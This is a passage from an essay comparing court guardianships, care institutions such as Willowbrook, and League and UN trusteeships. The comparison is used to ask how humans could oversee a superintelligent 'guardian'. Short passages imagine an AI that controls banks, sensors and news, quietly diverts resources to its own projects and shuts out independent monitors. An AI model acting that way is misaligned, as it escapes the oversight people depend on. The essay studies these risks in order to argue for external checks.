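Judges may not act even when someone raises concerns. ProPublica found that a New York guardian with more than 100 wards had used a care agency that she ran. A court examiner, a lawyer, another guardian and even a judge raised concerns, but in each case the judge in charge played them down or overrode them. In California, a conservator directed $2.7 million of her elderly clients' money to her husband's company with a judge's approval, according to CalMatters' *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband's company*. She said that she had disclosed the connection to the state's licensing bureau, which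 had never found that she broke any rule. After reporters began asking questions, the court reassigned the judge, and his replacement doubted that he could approve the arrangement.

### What investigators found

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, looked at the worst of these cases in *Guardianships* (2010). It chose 20 closed cases in which a court or disciplinary body had found a guardian guilty or liable. Together the guardians had improperly taken $5.4 million from 158 people.

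In 6 of the 20 cases, the court had not screened the guardian properly. In one, a Missouri taxi driver with a conviction for armed robbery became conservator for an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and embezzled more than $640,000, spending some of it on a Hummer and gifts to exotic dancers. County workers found the man in the conservator's basement, dehydrated and wearing a diaper.

In 12 cases, courts failed to supervise the guardian after appointment. A Colorado conservator filed no financial reports for three years, and court examiners told the family they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with the problem. Some losses resemble Ruth's on a larger scale. An Alaskan agency bought mental health services for a veteran at rates 1,500 per cent higher than necessary, and his $90,000 inheritance was almost gone within three years. In Washington State, a guardian kept filing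 motions against her ward's written wishes, which earned her $20,000 in legal fees. She received a disciplinary letter and was still guardian to 86 people when GAO published its findings.

GAO's investigators also invented two applicants for guardianship certification. One had $30,000 of debt and a repossessed car, and the other used a dead person's Social Security number. Both were certified in New York and North Carolina and met the requirements in Illinois and Nevada, passing an exam where the state had one. Nobody checked their credit history or noticed that the Social Security number belonged to a dead person, and the proctors who asked for identification accepted fake driver's licences.

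These results show how abuse can happen, but not how common it is. GAO picked cases of proven wrongdoing and tested states whose checks looked weak. It said it could not generalize either result to all guardians.

Nevada, one of those four states, soon had a much larger scandal. April Parks ran a business called A Private Professional Guardian, and courts put her in charge of hundreds of elderly and disabled people around Las Vegas. The Associated Press (2018) reported that she and her office manager overbilled them and siphoned money from their accounts for more than six years. A grand jury indicted her on more than 200 felony charges, and the Boulder City Review reported at least 150 victims.

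Prosecutors put the total at just over $550,000, or an average of less than $4,000 for each of 150 victims. A theft that small is easy to hide among a year's bills, so a judge reviewing one ward's account might have seen only somewhat high charges. The pattern was much clearer across all her wards, but courts supervise guardians case by case.

Parks pleaded the equivalent of no contest, and in January 2019 a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison, according to the Las Vegas Sun. The Vegas Voice, a monthly paper for older people, had reported on the guardianship system before the Las Vegas Review-Journal investigated it, according to a Review-Journal editorial reprinted in NASGA's *Victims of guardianship travesty finally receive justice* (2019). Nevada later changed its law.

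### Britney Spears and the choice of a lawyer

The singer Britney Spears was 26 when a Los Angeles court put her under a conservatorship in February 2008, after two stays in hospital for psychiatric evaluation. Her father took control of her personal and financial affairs (Thompson 2021). Spears wanted the lawyer Adam Streisand to represent her, but the court held that she lacked the capacity to hire him and appointed Samuel Ingham, who represented her for the next 13 years.

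Spears needed a lawyer to contest the claim that she could not run her own life, but the court treated that same incapacity as a reason she could not choose one. During the conservatorship she released four albums and performed for years in Las Vegas. Her earnings paid for her own lawyer, her father's salary and the lawyers who defended his control.

In June 2021 Spears told the court that the conservatorship was abusive and that she had not known she could ask to end it. The following month Judge Brenda Penny let Spears choose her own lawyer, Mathew Rosengart. Penny suspended Spears's father as conservator in September and ended the conservatorship on 12 November. He denied mistreating his daughter and said he had acted in her interests.

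The conservatorship had lasted more than 13 years, and it ended within four months of her choosing her own lawyer. Rosengart had help that most wards' lawyers don't, including worldwide press coverage and fans demonstrating outside the courthouse. But the sequence suggests that a lawyer is much less useful to a ward when someone else chooses the lawyer.

### What the reforms changed

Many of the reforms aim to prevent unnecessary guardianships. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, completed the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act in 2017. Maine and Washington were the first states to enact it. Washington's version required Ruth's brother to show that nothing less restrictive would meet her needs. The model act counts supported decision-making as one of the less restrictive alternatives.

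It also addresses the steps by which Ruth lost her money. An emergency appointment lasts up to 60 days, and the court can extend it once. If a judge makes the appointment without notifying the ward, the court must hold a hearing within five days. A guardian who thinks a relative is dangerous can keep that relative away for about a week, but generally needs a court order to do so for longer. The court can also require the guardian to tell certain people, such as Ruth's brother, before moving the ward.

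In 2010, state court administrators called for a lawyer in every guardianship case. California went further in 2021, after Spears's testimony, with a law that lets people facing or living under a conservatorship choose their own lawyer, even if their capacity is in doubt. The lawyer must argue for what the client wants. A 2022 law requires courts to consider supported decision-making and other alternatives before imposing a conservatorship, and makes conservatorships easier to end.

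California's supervision of professionals has improved less. The 2021 law was also supposed to make courts notify the state's Professional Fiduciaries Bureau when judges punish a fiduciary. CalMatters' April 2026 investigation *A false front* found that the bureau blacks out most of what fiduciaries report about themselves each year. The public can see whether a fiduciary reported being removed from a case, but not the case number or the reason.

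In June 2026 California's attorney general announced the arrest of a licensed Los Angeles fiduciary, Gregory Oveross, and his accountant, accusing them of taking over $6 million from five clients between 2018 and 2025 (*Attorney General Bonta Announces the Arrest of Los Angeles Area Licensed Fiduciary*, 2026). Both have pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors allege that Oveross altered bank statements and court reports (CalMatters, *The state says he stole millions from California seniors*). CalMatters also found from court records that he left key parts of his reports blank. If banks sent statements directly to the court, a fiduciary could not alter them first. A clerk could have noticed the blanks without any new law.

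Other states and the federal government have acted too, though often on elder abuse in general. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 to strengthen protections for older adults facing abuse, neglect or financial exploitation (Miller 2026, *It's now signed into law*). In 2017 Congress authorised grants to improve state guardianship systems, but Teaster and colleagues found that it had never funded them. A separate federal programme gave money to the highest courts of ten states. Federal prosecutors can also pursue guardians who steal Social Security payments, and they won a conviction in one such case in Washington, D.C., in August 2026.

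### Whether any of it reduces abuse

Nobody has shown that the new laws have reduced abuse. Teaster and colleagues write that data are still needed on questions such as which safeguards prevent abuse and which kinds of monitoring detect it. A state can't tell whether a reform has reduced the number of abusive guardians if it couldn't count them beforehand.

Avoiding guardianships will reduce abuse by guardians, but it may not reduce abuse overall. A power of attorney, for example, is a document that lets someone choose a friend to manage their money without involving a court. It is less restrictive than a conservatorship, but the friend usually doesn't have to file accounts. The review of press reports by Teaster and colleagues suggests that financial exploitation happens more often through powers of attorney than through guardianship. Alternatives to guardianship give people more freedom,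 which is a good reason to prefer them even if they are no safer.

The best evidence on monitoring comes from Minnesota, where all conservators must enter each transaction in an online system and professional auditors check the accounts. Boyko's team analysed more than 1,300 audited accounts. In 8.3 per cent of them, an auditor was concerned that the ward had lost money. The team identified ten warning signs, such as more than 12 separate vehicle expenses in a year, that together predicted 80 per cent of these accounts. But the signs no longer clearly separated the worrying accounts from the rest when the team tested them on 13 months of new data. This often happens when researchers choose indicators to fit one set of cases, and it is a reason for courts to be cautious about relying on software to detect theft.

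The 8.3 per cent may overstate or understate the rate of theft, because some of those accounts contained typing errors or had innocent explanations, while a skilful thief might have passed the audit. But auditors had no such worry about roughly eleven accounts in twelve. This fits the view in *Adult Guardianship*, from AARP, an organisation for older Americans, that most guardians do their job properly.

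Most guardians are relatives, and many of them do tedious work for no pay. The scandals give a misleading picture of them because newspapers don't report routine work, such as paying a father's gas bill on time. But some relatives do steal. In the Washington, D.C. case, a woman and her late father were guardians to her grandmother, who had severe cognitive impairments. They took more than $100,000 from the grandmother's bank accounts, and the woman spent money on jewellery, designer shoes and football tickets, according to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Maryland Woman Found Guilty of Financial Exploitation of an Elderly Incapacitated Victim* (2026).

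Some officials who investigated suspected fraud told Teaster and colleagues that most of their cases involved family guardians. Relatives could still be more honest than professionals if there are many more of them. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 guardians are relatives and 200 are professionals, and that 2 per cent of the relatives and 5 per cent of the professionals steal. Then 16 relatives and 10 professionals would be dishonest. But if each professional had 20 wards and each relative had one, the dishonest professionals could steal from 200 people and the dishonest relatives from only 16.

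It therefore makes sense to supervise guardians with many wards much more closely than a daughter with one. Heavier paperwork for everyone could discourage relatives from serving, which would leave more wards with professionals. The National Center for State Courts has been working with two courts on a lighter method. A monitoring company watches a ward's accounts and alerts the court to suspicious transactions. This would add little work for guardians and prevent them from hiding a withdrawal by leaving it out of their reports.

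### Finding out without asking the guardian

A careless guardian's own paperwork can reveal abuse. The courts' files contained evidence of most of the abuses that the Los Angeles Times uncovered, but nobody had acted on it. Catching a careful guardian requires information from a source the guardian does not control, such as a bank, a nurse or a visiting relative.

A superintelligent guardian would have no use for luxuries like a Hummer, but people would still need a way to check whether it was working for their good. Its own assurance would not be enough, since April Parks also told courts that she was protecting her wards. Crude harms would be obvious, but people would find it much harder to tell how much of the world's energy and computing power the guardian was using for its own projects when each project had a plausible justification, as the invoices in Ruth's file did.

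A court can write to Ruth's bank because her guardian does not run it. A guardian with decisive power over humanity might run the banks, the power stations and the sensors, and write most of the news. The condition would then hold only for what people could see for themselves, and for records and instruments they had kept out of the guardian's control.

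## What happens inside institutions of care

April Parks harmed her wards for money, but much of the harm in orphanages, state hospitals and nursing homes came from people who gained nothing by it. Some had taken the job because they wanted to help. Governments and churches had founded these places to protect people. The harm came partly from the way of life inside them, which gave staff power over almost everything a resident did.

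### Life under a single authority

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Asylums* (1961), called such places "total institutions". People in them sleep, work and spend their free time in one place, whereas most people do these things in different places, with different companions and under different authorities. They live in large groups whose members the staff treat alike, on a timetable that officials draw up to serve the institution's aims. Goffman applied the term to prisons, barracks and monasteries as well as to orphanages and mental hospitals.

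Living under several authorities protects people in ways they rarely notice. Before her stroke, Ruth could complain to her friends about a bullying manager and look for another job without losing her home. In a total institution, the person who bullies her may also decide when she eats, who visits her and whether a doctor hears about her bruises.

Goffman based much of the book on a year at St. Elizabeths, a federal mental hospital in Washington with more than 7,000 patients. He worked as an aide to the athletic director, and only a few administrators knew why he had come. He concluded that much of the patients' apparently bizarre behaviour was a reasonable response to the hospital. Suppose a patient who has no other way to get attention bangs a cup on the table, and a nurse records this as a symptom. The hospital then has new evidence that he needs to be there. St. Elizabeths did not let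 patients see their medical records, so they could not check what nurses had written about them.

The psychiatrist Matthew Gambino, in *Erving Goffman's Asylums and Institutional Culture in the Mid-twentieth-century United States* (2013), argues that Goffman missed much of what happened in the institution. Patients at St. Elizabeths ran two newspapers, in which they complained about a rule on medical records and about losing the vote. They also elected ward councils, which Goffman dismissed as another way for staff to extend their control. In the 1960s, patients in the hospital's forensic division won looser visiting rules, a library and a legal assistance project. Goffman's book contains no sign that he interviewed patients in detail.

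Gambino argues persuasively that institutions differ and that residents can improve them. But he acknowledges that not everyone had these opportunities, and that most public hospitals of the time were more restrictive. The councils could also advise staff but not overrule them. When patients asked for privileges, for example, a board of other patients could only make recommendations to the medical staff.

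### Willowbrook

New York built the Willowbrook State School on Staten Island for 4,000 people with intellectual disabilities. By 1969 it held more than 6,200, according to NCD's *Forty Years After The Willowbrook Consent Decree* (2015). Senator Robert Kennedy had visited in 1965 and compared it to a snake pit, with residents living in filth and rags. The state responded with a five-year improvement plan, but conditions were terrible again by the early 1970s.

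*Willowbrook State School*, a history of the scandal, describes how set visiting hours and limited access to most of the buildings kept parents from seeing the worst of how their children lived. Many parents also had no other source of help. From the 1950s, researchers led by Saul Krugman deliberately infected some newly admitted children with hepatitis, with their parents' written consent. When overcrowding closed Willowbrook to ordinary admissions in 1964, the research unit still had beds, and some parents learned of them from letters about the study. Written consent proves very little if parents can get a bed only by enrolling their child in the experiment.

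Two Willowbrook doctors, William Bronston and Michael Wilkins, told families and the local community how understaffing and overcrowding were harming residents. Jane Kurtin of the Staten Island Advance published daily articles about Willowbrook for a month in the autumn of 1971, according to the College of Staten Island. Willowbrook dismissed Wilkins, who then helped the television reporter Geraldo Rivera get inside with a camera crew, using a key that NYU's *Exposé of Willowbrook State School* describes as stolen. Rivera's film aired in January 1972, and many New Yorkers saw for the first time how the state had been treating the residents.

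Residents and their families sued that March. In 1973, Judge Orrin Judd noted that the state's own expert witness had described Willowbrook as "based on the wrong concept in the wrong place with the wrong plan". Judd held that the residents had a constitutional right to protection from harm, even if nobody had forced them to enter. He ordered emergency improvements but refused to close the institution or release its residents.

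The two sides settled in April 1975. Judd (1975), in *New York State Ass'n for Retard. Ch., Inc. v. Carey*, approved 29 pages of standards covering 23 subjects, from staffing to therapy, and a panel to monitor whether the state met them. He explained that the settlement went further than his earlier order because people can suffer harm both from neglect and from conditions that make them lose abilities or prevent them from developing any. The state agreed to create homes in the community and to shrink Willowbrook to 250 beds or fewer within six years.

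The state missed that deadline. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Nysarc & Parisi v. Carey*, another judge found in 1982 that it had broken the agreement and ordered the appointment of a special master to supervise it. An appeals court upheld the appointment in 1983 but found that the judge had been wrong to refuse the state's request to modify the agreement. Willowbrook closed in 1987.

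Outsiders continued to watch over the people who had lived there. In January 2000, their lawyers persuaded a judge to temporarily stop the state from moving one man from a psychiatric centre to another institution. The dispute ended in 2003, when the state agreed to create a place for him in a community home. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), a permanent injunction from 1993 keeps this monitoring in force until the last former resident covered by the case dies. The monitoring is expensive, and in 2019 a court awarded the NYCLU's lawyers almost $2.8 million in fees.

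Moving people into smaller homes did not end the need for outside visitors, because without them a house with a dozen residents can be as closed as a hospital. In 2020 The New York Times reported allegations that staff had beaten former Willowbrook residents in a state-run group home in the Bronx.

### How common abuse was

In 2024, New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry into Abuse in Care estimated that up to 200,000 of the about 655,000 people in state and church care between 1950 and 2019 suffered abuse, or almost a third. At the Lake Alice psychiatric hospital, staff punished children with electric shocks and painful injections. The authorities put Māori children in care at far higher rates than other children, and many lost touch with their language and relatives, as Native American children did in boarding schools.

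The estimate comes from multiplying rates of abuse found in other research by the number of people in care, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. It also includes foster children, so we can't tell from it how much of the abuse was due to institutions. But even a third of the estimate would be more than 60,000 people, far too many to blame on a few cruel employees.

### Experiments on leaving and on choosing

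Children in orphanages often do badly, but that alone doesn't prove that orphanages harm them, since the children may have been ill or neglected before they arrived. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, led by Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah, addressed this problem by assigning children at random. It began in 2001 with 136 children aged between 6 and 31 months in Romanian institutions, placing 68 with foster families and leaving the other 68 in usual care.

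At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to usual care. Children from the same city who had always lived with their families averaged 109. Children who moved into foster care before age two generally gained more than those who moved later.

Because the children were randomly assigned to foster care or usual care, the eight-point difference is strong evidence that family care helped. It may understate the benefit, because the authorities could still move children in usual care to families, and the researchers counted those children in their original group. But the project recruited, paid and supported its own foster parents, so a badly run foster system might achieve less. The gap between the foster children and the children who had always lived at home is harder to interpret, because children were not randomly assigned to those two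 groups.

The experiment was ethically uncomfortable because the researchers left half the children in institutions they believed were harmful. They could defend it because Bucharest had almost no foster care, and the study created foster places that would not otherwise have existed.

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested a much smaller change in a Connecticut nursing home in 1976. The administrator told 47 residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could rearrange their furniture, choose a plant to look after, and decide which night to watch a film. He told 44 residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for making them happy. Nurses watered the plants these residents were given, and the staff chose their film night. Three weeks later, the researchers judged that 93 per cent of the first group had improved, compared with 21 per cent of the second.

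The study became famous for its follow-up eighteen months later, when 7 of the 47 residents with more responsibility had died (15 per cent), compared with 13 of the other 44 (30 per cent). Rodin and Langer first reported this difference as statistically significant, but published a correction in 1978 because they had miscalculated. If responsibility had no effect on survival, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 9 times in 100, above the usual cut-off of 5. The experiment also compared only two floors, so a kinder nurse on one could explain part of any difference.

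The findings on mood and activity are more believable than the finding on deaths. They also suggest that a guardian can do harm by helping too much. Both floors had plants and films, but the second group had less work to do. If Ruth lived on that group's floor, she would lose the small decisions she still had, even though nobody mistreated her.

In 1978, a federal judge ordered Pennsylvania to replace an institution called Pennhurst with community services. James Conroy and Valerie Bradley led a study that followed the 1,154 people living there at the time. Those who moved out gained more everyday skills than similar people who stayed. Most families had opposed the move, but many changed their minds after seeing the results.

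The people who left Pennhurst weren't chosen at random, and officials may have moved those with the best prospects first. Matching them with similar people who stayed reduces this problem but can't remove it. Researchers later disagreed about whether people who left institutions in California died sooner than those who stayed. Still, Pennhurst counts against the assumption that people who have spent decades in an institution can't live anywhere else.

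### What the law requires

Nicholas Romeo, a man with a profound intellectual disability, suffered at least 63 injuries at Pennhurst, and his mother sued. In *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people whom a state has committed to an institution have a right to reasonable safety, to freedom from unnecessary restraint, and to enough training to secure both. The Court later refused to extend this protection to Joshua DeShaney because he was in his father's custody rather than the state's.

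But the Court also told judges to presume a qualified professional's decision valid unless it departed substantially from accepted professional judgement. Judges know less than doctors about how to treat people like Romeo, but professionals ran Willowbrook, and accepted practice at the time included places very like it. A court that applied the same rule to a superintelligence would hardly ever overrule it.

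*Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999) went further by giving some residents a way to leave. Lois Curtis and Elaine Wilson stayed in a Georgia psychiatric hospital after the professionals treating them had concluded that they could live in the community. The U.S. Supreme Court held that keeping people in institutions without justification is discrimination under the Americans with Disabilities Act. A state must offer a place in the community if its professionals consider it appropriate, the person does not object, and the state can reasonably provide it given its resources and the needs of others. A resident whose doctors did not support the move would have a much weaker claim, and a state could still argue that it lacked the money.

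Both cases began after someone had already suffered for years. The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, which came into force in 2006, aims to prevent abuse before anyone complains. States that join it must let international and national inspectors visit places where people are deprived of their liberty, including psychiatric hospitals and some care homes. Inspectors can choose which places to visit, see records and interview people in private. They can only recommend changes, and the United States has not joined. Even so, the parents at Willowbrook would have been glad of private interviews with outside inspectors who could return.

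### Whether a comfortable home can be a cage

English law has had to decide whether people need visits and reviews like these even in pleasant places, where they are harder to justify than in terrible ones.

*P v Cheshire West and Chester Council* (2014) concerned three people who lacked the capacity to decide where to live. P, a man with cerebral palsy and Down's syndrome, lived in a staffed bungalow and often went out with a carer. MIG, a young woman with a learning disability, lived with her foster mother and was devoted to her. MIG had never tried to leave the house alone, but her foster mother would have stopped her if she had. Her sister MEG lived in a small residential home, where staff sometimes restrained her and gave her tranquillisers. If the state had deprived them of their liberty, the European Convention on Human Rights entitled all three to safeguards, including access to a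 court.

The UK Supreme Court held that the care arrangements for P and two sisters, all disabled, deprived them of their liberty. The decision was unanimous for P and four to three for the sisters. Lady Hale, who gave the lead judgment, said the test was whether a person is under continuous supervision and control and is not free to leave. It made no difference that the person was content, that the home was normal, or that the carers meant well. 39 Essex Chambers' *P v Cheshire West & Chester Council & another* (2014) records her reasoning that such a life would deprive her of her own liberty however enjoyable it was, so it must do the same to a disabled person, because "A gilded cage is still a cage." She wanted a regular independent check, which need not be elaborate, on whether the arrangements were still in the person's best interests.

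The safeguards for hospitals and care homes involved two independent assessors, a representative for the resident and a route to the Court of Protection. Many more people now qualified for them, and referrals in England rose from about 13,700 a year to 332,455, according to Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West in landmark deprivation of liberty ruling* (2026). Councils built up a backlog, and a safeguard applied a year late does little to help someone whom staff are mistreating now.

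The UK Supreme Court reconsidered the test in October 2025, when Northern Ireland's attorney general asked whether residents who lack capacity can consent to confinement by showing that they are happy. On 2 June 2026, seven justices unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. According to the court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), judges must now consider all the circumstances, including how normal the home is, why the restrictions exist and whether the person objects. In borderline cases, they should ask how closely the situation resembles imprisonment in a cell.

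Someone who cannot make a legally valid decision about where to live may now consent to confinement if they have a basic awareness of their situation and show that they accept it. Nobody may infer consent if there is serious doubt about what they feel. The Court thought that neither MIG nor MEG had been deprived of liberty under this test. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, note that MEG's outbursts did not change the Court's view. The Court left P's case open. It also held that someone so disabled that they cannot conceive of leaving is not deprived of liberty, because nobody is preventing them from doing anything.

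The Court had good reasons. It took residents' feelings seriously, and it thought the need for regular checks was a poor reason to stretch the meaning of "deprivation of liberty". MIG probably did not think of herself as detained. Local Government Lawyer reported that the charities opposing the change called it "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". Their barrister, Oliver Lewis, told the International Bar Association that residents might seem to consent because they depend on their carers, fear them or live in a closed culture.

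I think Lewis's worry is the more important one in practice. An inspector can easily see whether a door is locked and whether residents may leave, but contentment is much harder to judge, and the home's own staff see most of it. The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), warns that compliance is not automatically consent, and tells assessors to talk to relatives and watch for sedation and fear. It also tells care providers to refer cases to the council when they are unsure, so a home that is confident its residents are happy may never ask anyone to check.

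Legislators could solve this without returning to the 2014 test. They could require a short independent visit every year to everyone who lacks the capacity to choose where they live. This would give people like MIG the check that Hale wanted, without requiring a court to decide whether a foster home counts as detention. For now, courts are working out the new test case by case. *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI*, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy published only in late November 2026, describes the first detailed ruling on hospital treatment.

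### An institution with no outside

Institutions of care are tolerable only if outsiders can look inside and residents have somewhere else to live. Willowbrook's residents were eventually safer because reporters, lawyers and judges could look inside, and because the state could build them other homes. Either alone would have helped them much less. After Robert Kennedy visited in 1965, the residents stayed where they were. The Bronx group home later gave residents another place to live, but outsiders still needed to monitor it.

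People under a superintelligent guardian could have their own houses, interesting work and no timetable, unlike the residents of Willowbrook. But if one system ran the housing, the workplaces, the hospitals and the news, a single authority would govern every part of their lives, as it did for Goffman's inmates, even if nobody locked a door. Most might be content, and under the 2026 ruling their contentment would count as consent. Under the same ruling, people who had grown up unable to imagine any other arrangement would have no liberty to lose.

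Neither part of the condition would hold by default. Any outsiders would have to be humans or AIs that did not depend on the guardian, and a guardian with decisive power could keep them out. People would also need somewhere else to live that the guardian did not run. Moving between regions under Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" would not meet this requirement, because the same AI runs all of them.

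## Guardianship over whole peoples: mandates and trusteeship

Willowbrook's residents became safer once outsiders could see how the state treated them. After the First World War, the victors tried to build similar scrutiny into the government of entire countries. They put the former German colonies and Ottoman provinces under guardians instead of annexing them, as conquerors usually had. The guardians had to report every year to the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations.

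### Peoples as wards

The arrangement came from the League's founding treaty, the Covenant. The relevant passage, in the United Nations' *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, concerned peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves", whose well-being was "a sacred trust of civilization". "Advanced nations" would exercise "tutelage" over them on the League's behalf. The League called each of these nations a mandatory, and its authority over a territory a mandate.

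Mandates fell into three classes. Class A covered former Ottoman lands such as Iraq, which the Covenant provisionally recognised as independent nations in need of advice. In class B, mainly in central Africa, the mandatory power governed directly but had to prohibit abuses such as the slave trade. In class C, which included South West Africa (now Namibia) and several Pacific islands, the mandatory power could rule the territory as part of its own.

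A court would have needed evidence that Ruth was unable to look after herself before putting her under guardianship, but nobody tested whether these peoples could govern themselves. The Covenant's reasons for putting a territory in class C included its small population, its remoteness from "the centres of civilization", and its being next to the mandatory. These peoples became wards because their previous rulers had lost a war, while similar peoples in British and French colonies remained colonial subjects. The new status still had some value, because a mandatory had to justify its rule by the inhabitants' welfare, as John Stuart Mill had demanded of despots who governed "barbarians".

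### Supervision from Geneva

The Permanent Mandates Commission examined the yearly reports in Geneva. It had nine members at first and later ten. Most came from countries that held no mandates, and none could hold a post that made them directly dependent on their government. A representative of the mandatory power, sometimes the territory's own governor, answered the members' questions. The Commission then advised the League's Council, which made the decisions.

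The Commission achieved some improvements. In 1922 it objected that the border between British Tanganyika and Belgian Ruanda-Urundi harmed the people living there, and the two governments moved it. In 1924 it asked for more spending on public health in Tanganyika, and three years later it found that spending had risen considerably.

Inhabitants could complain to the Commission, but only through the government they were complaining about. If an official in South West Africa took a farmer's cattle, for example, the farmer had to hand his petition to the administration, which could add its own comments before sending it to Geneva. The Commission would reject petitions about matters a local court could deal with, as well as petitions that were incompatible with the mandate.

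In the mid-1920s, the Commission told the Council that it sometimes could not judge a petition without hearing the petitioner. The mandatories all objected that hearings would turn the Commission into a court and weaken their own authority. The Council agreed with them, so the Commission could question governors in person but could only read what petitioners wrote.

The Permanent Mandates Commission did not inspect the territories. In 1925 one member proposed a visit to Palestine, after the executive of the Palestine Arab Congress petitioned the League. The Swiss member said his own trip there had entirely changed his point of view. The British member replied that no mandatory power could accept an inquiry in which it was the defendant, and the Commission postponed its decision.

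The Council could do little against a determined mandatory, because it decided by unanimity and the mandatory had a vote on its own mandate. It was as if a judge could dismiss Ruth's brother only with his consent. The International Court of Justice (1966) knew of no case in which a mandatory had used this veto, and noted that mandatories sometimes stayed away from meetings so that the others could pass a decision. But the other members avoided forcing a mandatory to give way, so the absence of vetoes does not show that the Council was in control.

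### What the United Nations changed

The League dissolved itself in 1946, and the United Nations set up a trusteeship system to replace the mandates. Article 76 of the UN Charter made progress towards "self-government or independence" an explicit goal, whereas the Covenant had set no such goal for class B and C mandates.

Article 87 of the United Nations Charter let the General Assembly and a new Trusteeship Council accept petitions and send missions to the trust territories. Petitioners could now write to the UN directly, and some spoke in person. In 1947 Sylvanus Olympio told the Trusteeship Council that the border between British and French Togoland divided his people, the Ewe, and asked it to reunite them. A visiting mission wrote a special report on the question, which the Council considered in 1955, according to the United Nations. British Togoland voted to join what became Ghana, so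 Olympio did not get the union he wanted, but he led French Togoland to independence in 1960.

The UN still needed the guardian's cooperation, since its missions could visit a territory only at times agreed with the state that ran it. The League's Council could make binding decisions only if the guardian did not object. The UN General Assembly could outvote a guardian, but its resolutions were usually only recommendations. The International Court of Justice observed that neither organisation could coerce a guardian through its ordinary procedures.

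### South West Africa

South Africa refused to convert its mandate over South West Africa into a trusteeship, and no rule required it to. It argued that its duty to report had ended with the League. It also extended apartheid, its system of racial separation, to the territory.

Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued South Africa at the International Court of Justice in 1960. The Court ruled in 1962, by eight votes to seven, that it could hear the case, and it heard arguments and witnesses for much of 1965. In July 1966 it dismissed the claims without deciding whether South Africa had mistreated anyone. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote broke the tie, according to the Court's *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)*. The president, Sir Percy Spender, had been in the minority in 1962, and votes recorded by the American lawyer Bishop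 show that five of the six judges who joined him in 1966 had been too.

The majority divided the mandate's provisions into two kinds. The "special interests" provisions benefited League members, for example by letting their missionaries into the territory, and a member could go to court to defend those interests. The "conduct" provisions protected the inhabitants, but only the League as a body could insist on them, so no country could sue South Africa over how it treated the inhabitants.

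Critics objected that, with the League gone, this reading might leave nobody able to enforce the mandate. The International Court of Justice answered that it had to accept the consequences of the law and could not invent a right to avoid them. It also reasoned that the founders, who had deliberately made it impossible for the Council to impose its views on a mandatory, were unlikely to have let any single member do so through a court.

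This is a plausible account of what the founders intended. The states that designed the system also held most of the mandates, and were unlikely to agree to let forty or fifty others sue them. But the ruling let a guardian escape its duties by outlasting its supervisor. In Ruth's case, by contrast, if the judge retires, another takes over and her brother must keep reporting. A Pakistani delegate told AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African states, that the Court had dismissed a laudable claim on a technical ground.

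Three months later, the General Assembly declared the mandate ended, but South Africa stayed. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion on the Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence* (1971) held by thirteen votes to two that its presence was illegal. The Court reasoned that the UN had succeeded to the League's supervision, that a serious breach of an agreement can justify ending it, and that the wrongdoer need not consent to its ending. South Africa had offered evidence about the purposes of its policy and proposed a plebiscite supervised jointly with the Court. The Court needed neither, because nobody disputed that South Africa was separating people by race, which denied them fundamental rights.

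The Court also told UN members not to support South Africa's rule over the territory. Members could still recognise South Africa's registrations of births, deaths and marriages there, so that the inhabitants would not suffer for their guardian's wrongdoing. The Organization of African Unity's *Resolution on Namibia* (1971), issued by African heads of state who were meeting that week, called on the Security Council to discuss enforcement.

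The 1971 opinion made South Africa's rule harder to defend, but South Africa stayed for almost nineteen more years. Ending its rule took a war and a deal between foreign powers. South Africa fought a long war against SWAPO, the main independence movement, and also fought Cuban troops in neighbouring Angola. In 1988 it accepted a settlement, mediated by the United States, that linked the territory's independence to Cuba's withdrawal from Angola. Namibia became independent in March 1990.

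### Nauru's claim against its guardian

Supervision also failed to prevent a harm that was easy to see. Australia, New Zealand and Britain jointly held Nauru, a small Pacific island, first under a mandate and then under trusteeship, and Australia ran it. Companies, and later a body owned by the three governments, mined its phosphate for fertiliser and left much of the island as bare limestone pinnacles. In 1929 the Mandates Commission praised improvements in the treatment of Chinese labourers there, but these improvements did nothing to restore the land. The United Nations recorded visits by its missions in 1962 and 1965.

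Nauru became independent in 1968 and sued Australia at the International Court of Justice in 1989, asking it to pay for restoring land that miners had exhausted before independence. Australia objected that the claim was too late, that the end of the trusteeship had settled the matter, and that the Court could not judge Australia's conduct without also judging New Zealand's and Britain's. In *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992), the Court rejected these objections and let the main claim proceed, but upheld an objection to a separate claim over the mining body's overseas assets.

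The Court never decided whether Australia had broken its trust. The two countries signed a settlement on 10 August 1993, according to the International Court of Justice's *Other documents*, and ended the case the following month.

Nauru nearly obtained the final account that Blackstone thought a guardian owed a grown ward. Once it was a state, it could sue in its own name, whereas the inhabitants of South West Africa had needed Ethiopia and Liberia to sue for them. But it still needed a court whose authority Australia had accepted in advance, and a settlement could not make up for the decades in which Nauruans had lost the use of their land.

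### Why the guardianships ended

All eleven trusteeships had ended by 1994, as the United Nations' *Trust Territories that have achieved self-determination* sets out:

| Territory | Run by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British Togoland | Britain | Joined Ghana, 1957 |
| Somaliland | Italy | Joined British Somaliland to form Somalia, 1960 |
| French Togoland | France | Independent as Togo, 1960 |
| French Cameroons | France | Independent as Cameroon, 1960 |
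| British Cameroons | Britain | North joined Nigeria and south joined Cameroon, 1961 |
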